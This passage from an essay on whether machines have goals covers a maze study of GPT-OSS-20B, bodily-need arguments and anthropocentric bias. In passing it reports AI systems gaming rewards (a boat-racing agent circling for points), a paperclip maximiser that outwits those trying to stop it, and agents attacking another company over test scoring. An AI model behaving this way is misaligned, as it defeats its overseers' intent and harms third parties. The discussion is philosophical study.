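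This evidence is weak. It is doubtful that a network that sorts points into two groups has a goal at all, and the researchers acknowledge that their guessing program may have been the wrong kind. They also gave it only the networks' fixed settings, not the activity those settings produce when a network runs, and it would be similarly hard to tell what a person currently wants from only the wiring of their brain.

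### A language model in a maze

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied both the behaviour and the internal activity of GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model from OpenAI, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had it navigate mazes written out as text, choosing one move at a time to reach a goal square.

The model always chose a best possible move when no walls were in the way, but did so only 66.6% of the time in the most complicated mazes. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start with the goal, made no significant difference. This suggests the model was responding to where the goal was and hadn't just learned to favour one direction.

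In one kind of maze, the model needed a key to open a door that blocked its way, and it fetched the key in every run. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, it picked up the key in only 17% of runs. This is a little like an outcome devaluation test, and the model mostly passes it.

The key still had some effect on the model's moves, though. Of the moves that took the model out of its way, 75% were towards the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key 67% of the time. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with making progress in games.

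People get distracted like this too. In a report on whether AI systems might scheme against their developers, Carlsmith distinguishes "clean" from "messy" goal-directedness. A clean system would store its goal in one place and have general reasoning machinery that could serve any other goal equally well. In a messy one, goals are mixed with impulses, rules of thumb and skills. Carlsmith suspects that people are somewhere between the two. They can work out how to do a task they have never seen before, but they also reach into a cookie jar on impulse as they walk past it. So a machine that sometimes goes after useless keys could still have goals as people do.

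Arghal and colleagues also tested whether the model's wrong moves came from wrong beliefs. They trained a second program to predict what was in each square of the maze from the model's internal activity. It got about 70% of the squares right and placed the goal, on average, less than two squares from its true position. On average, 58% of the model's wrong moves would have been right if the maze had matched the map this program produced. The model may therefore have been heading for the goal but mistaken about where things were.

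This result is weaker than it sounds. The model had only four moves to choose from, so a wrong map would sometimes make a wrong move look right by luck. If the map captured what the model believed, it should explain the model's moves better than the real maze does. But about 87% of the moves were right for the real maze and only 82.5% for the map. The map did better than the maze when the researchers let the map include several possible positions for the model and the goal, but that also makes it easier for a move to count as right.

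We also don't know whether the map affects what the model does. When the researchers changed the model's internal activity at a single layer, its moves stayed the same. They had to change every layer at once to affect its moves. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes using similar interventions to distinguish a system that stores a goal from one that only appears to have one. For GPT-OSS-20B, the evidence from behaviour is still better than the evidence from internal activity.

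Outside the laboratory, investigators already use motives to explain what AI agents do. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) attributes an attack by OpenAI's agents on another company mainly to the agents' interest in how a test's scoring worked.

### Does a goal require a body that can die?

The respondent's examples, eating and sleeping, suggest a different standard. Perhaps only something with needs can have goals of its own. A living body dies if it can't use food and water to rebuild itself, but a thermostat is unharmed if the room stays cold. On this argument, the temperature matters only to the people in the room, so keeping it warm is their goal.

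By this argument, a paperclip maximiser is no more goal-directed than a thermostat, because somebody else gave it its goal and it doesn't need paperclips to keep running. It would presumably protect itself, but only because a broken machine can't make paperclips, and it might end by turning its own parts into paperclips. Still, that would be an odd conclusion about a machine that outwits everyone who tries to stop it.

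A defender of the argument could reply that the maximiser's goal is not its own. But natural selection gave people their appetites, and nobody thinks a person's hunger is therefore somebody else's. A hunger striker's goal harms their body, yet it seems as much their own as any goal could be.

Another answer is to build machines with something like needs. Keramati and Gutkin describe hunger in equations, which a computer can use to simulate a rat that looks for food as its simulated deficit grows. Buckner (2021) suggests in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* that neural networks be given signals such as fatigue, digestion and tissue damage, though to help them learn better rather than to give them goals.

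Levine describes a more general way to write down a bodily goal, which comes from theoretical neuroscience. The goal is a set of probabilities for what a creature would like to sense, and the creature acts to make its sensations unsurprising by that standard. The surprise of a sensation is

−log₂(probability that the goal gives to it)

Suppose a creature's goal gives a probability of 95% to a body temperature of about 37°C and 5% to being colder. Being at 37°C then has a surprise of 0.07 bits and being colder has 4.3 bits, so the creature puts on a coat to reduce its surprise. We could write the same equation for a thermostat by giving 95% to a room temperature of 20°C, because the equation describes what a system steers towards, whether or not the system needs it.

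The defender can say something similar about the simulated rat, because nothing happens to the computer if the rat starves. A laptop is a harder case, because it regulates its own temperature, which it has to keep within limits to go on working. When its processor gets hot, its fan speeds up, and if that doesn't help, the laptop slows down or switches itself off before the heat can ruin it, so Shah's relatives may have been closer to the truth than they seemed.

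The defender can answer that a body constantly renews itself while a laptop doesn't repair its processor, but it is hard to see why this difference should decide whether something has goals. Someone on dialysis depends on equipment and nurses to do part of their body's work, and they may still want very much to get to their daughter's wedding. Bodily needs explain where many human goals come from, but they are a poor test of whether a person or a machine has goals.

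### Unfair to machines, or too generous?

We might apply even a good standard more strictly to machines than to people. Buckner calls one form of this "anthropofabulation", which means judging animals or machines against an exaggerated idea of what people can do. On this view, people reason coolly and see their own motives directly. Psychologists have made a related mistake in some studies comparing apes with children, where the children sat on the lap of someone they knew while the chimpanzees faced a stranger through a plastic screen.

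Critics complain that AI systems trained with rewards find ways to collect the reward without solving the real problem, but Buckner gives an example of people doing the same. One AI system, playing a boat-racing game, kept going round in circles to collect points. Some people who played the video game *Fallout 4* spent twelve hours building and dismantling statues of a baseball player, because each statue earned them a little experience. Nobody concludes that these players couldn't pursue a goal. They had found one that the game's designers hadn't intended, and we could describe the AI system in the same way.

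The sceptic on LessWrong avoids half of this mistake by recognising that people often don't have a clear aim in mind before they act. But the sceptic still treats having such an aim as the standard for having a goal, and so concludes that people may not have any goals. It might be better to change the standard if hardly anyone meets it.

Millière and Rathkopf (2026) point out another asymmetry in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*. When a person does badly on a test, psychologists consider whether the person was nervous or misunderstood the instructions. When a language model does badly, researchers tend to conclude that it lacks the ability, but they hesitate to credit it with the ability when it does well. In one study, people did better than models at following sentences with several clauses nested inside one another, but only the people had received instructions and training.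 When another researcher gave models a few examples first, the models did as well as people or better.

An animal that recognises itself in a mirror may still not rub a mark off its face, because it doesn't care about the mark. Similarly, a machine that is trying to reach a goal may fail because it isn't able to. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a method by Tom Everitt and colleagues that tries to separate a lack of ability from a lack of trying. Everitt's team first measures what a model can do, then works out how well it could do a task if it used those abilities fully, and finally sees how close it comes.

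Millière and Rathkopf also warn against denying that a machine has an ability just because it does the task differently from people. If a model has learned a general method of addition, it can add, even if no child would add that way. By the same reasoning, we shouldn't deny that a machine has a goal just because nothing in it resembles hunger.

People can also be too quick to credit machines with goals. Buckner describes an experiment by Ehsan and colleagues with a program that played the video game *Frogger*. One version explained its moves using reasons collected from human players, another just announced each move, and a third reported the numbers behind its choice. People liked the human-sounding reasons best, although these had no direct causal connection with the program's decisions, and liked the numbers, the most accurate explanation, least. If people prefer a made-up motive to a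 true account of how a machine works, then finding it natural to talk about a machine's motives isn't good evidence that it has any.

Levine thinks that calculators can't have goals, but that AI agents increasingly can. When an agent books the wrong flight, its user asks what it was trying to do. We can investigate this as we would for a person, by changing the circumstances and seeing what happens. If the airport closes and the agent looks for a train to the same city, it was probably trying to get its user there. If the user cancels the trip and the agent keeps booking hotels, it may have been following a routine.

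The table below applies this test, along with the standards of prediction and bodily need, to the cases discussed so far.

| Case | Does assuming a goal help to predict it? | Does it change course when the outcome is no longer worth having? | Does it keep itself going? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | No | No | No |
| Twitching robot | No | No | No |
| Thermostat | Yes, but no more than a one-line rule does | No, it will heat an empty house | No |
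| Laptop | Only for people who don't know how it works | No | Partly, by preventing overheating |
| GPT-OSS-20B in a maze | Yes | Mostly, but useless keys still attract it | No |
| Hungry person | Yes | Usually, unless habit takes over | Yes |
| Sleeping person | Little, since time awake and the body clock predict sleep well | No | Yes |
| Paperclip maximiser | Yes | It drops means that stop working, but never stops valuing paperclips | Only while that helps it make paperclips |
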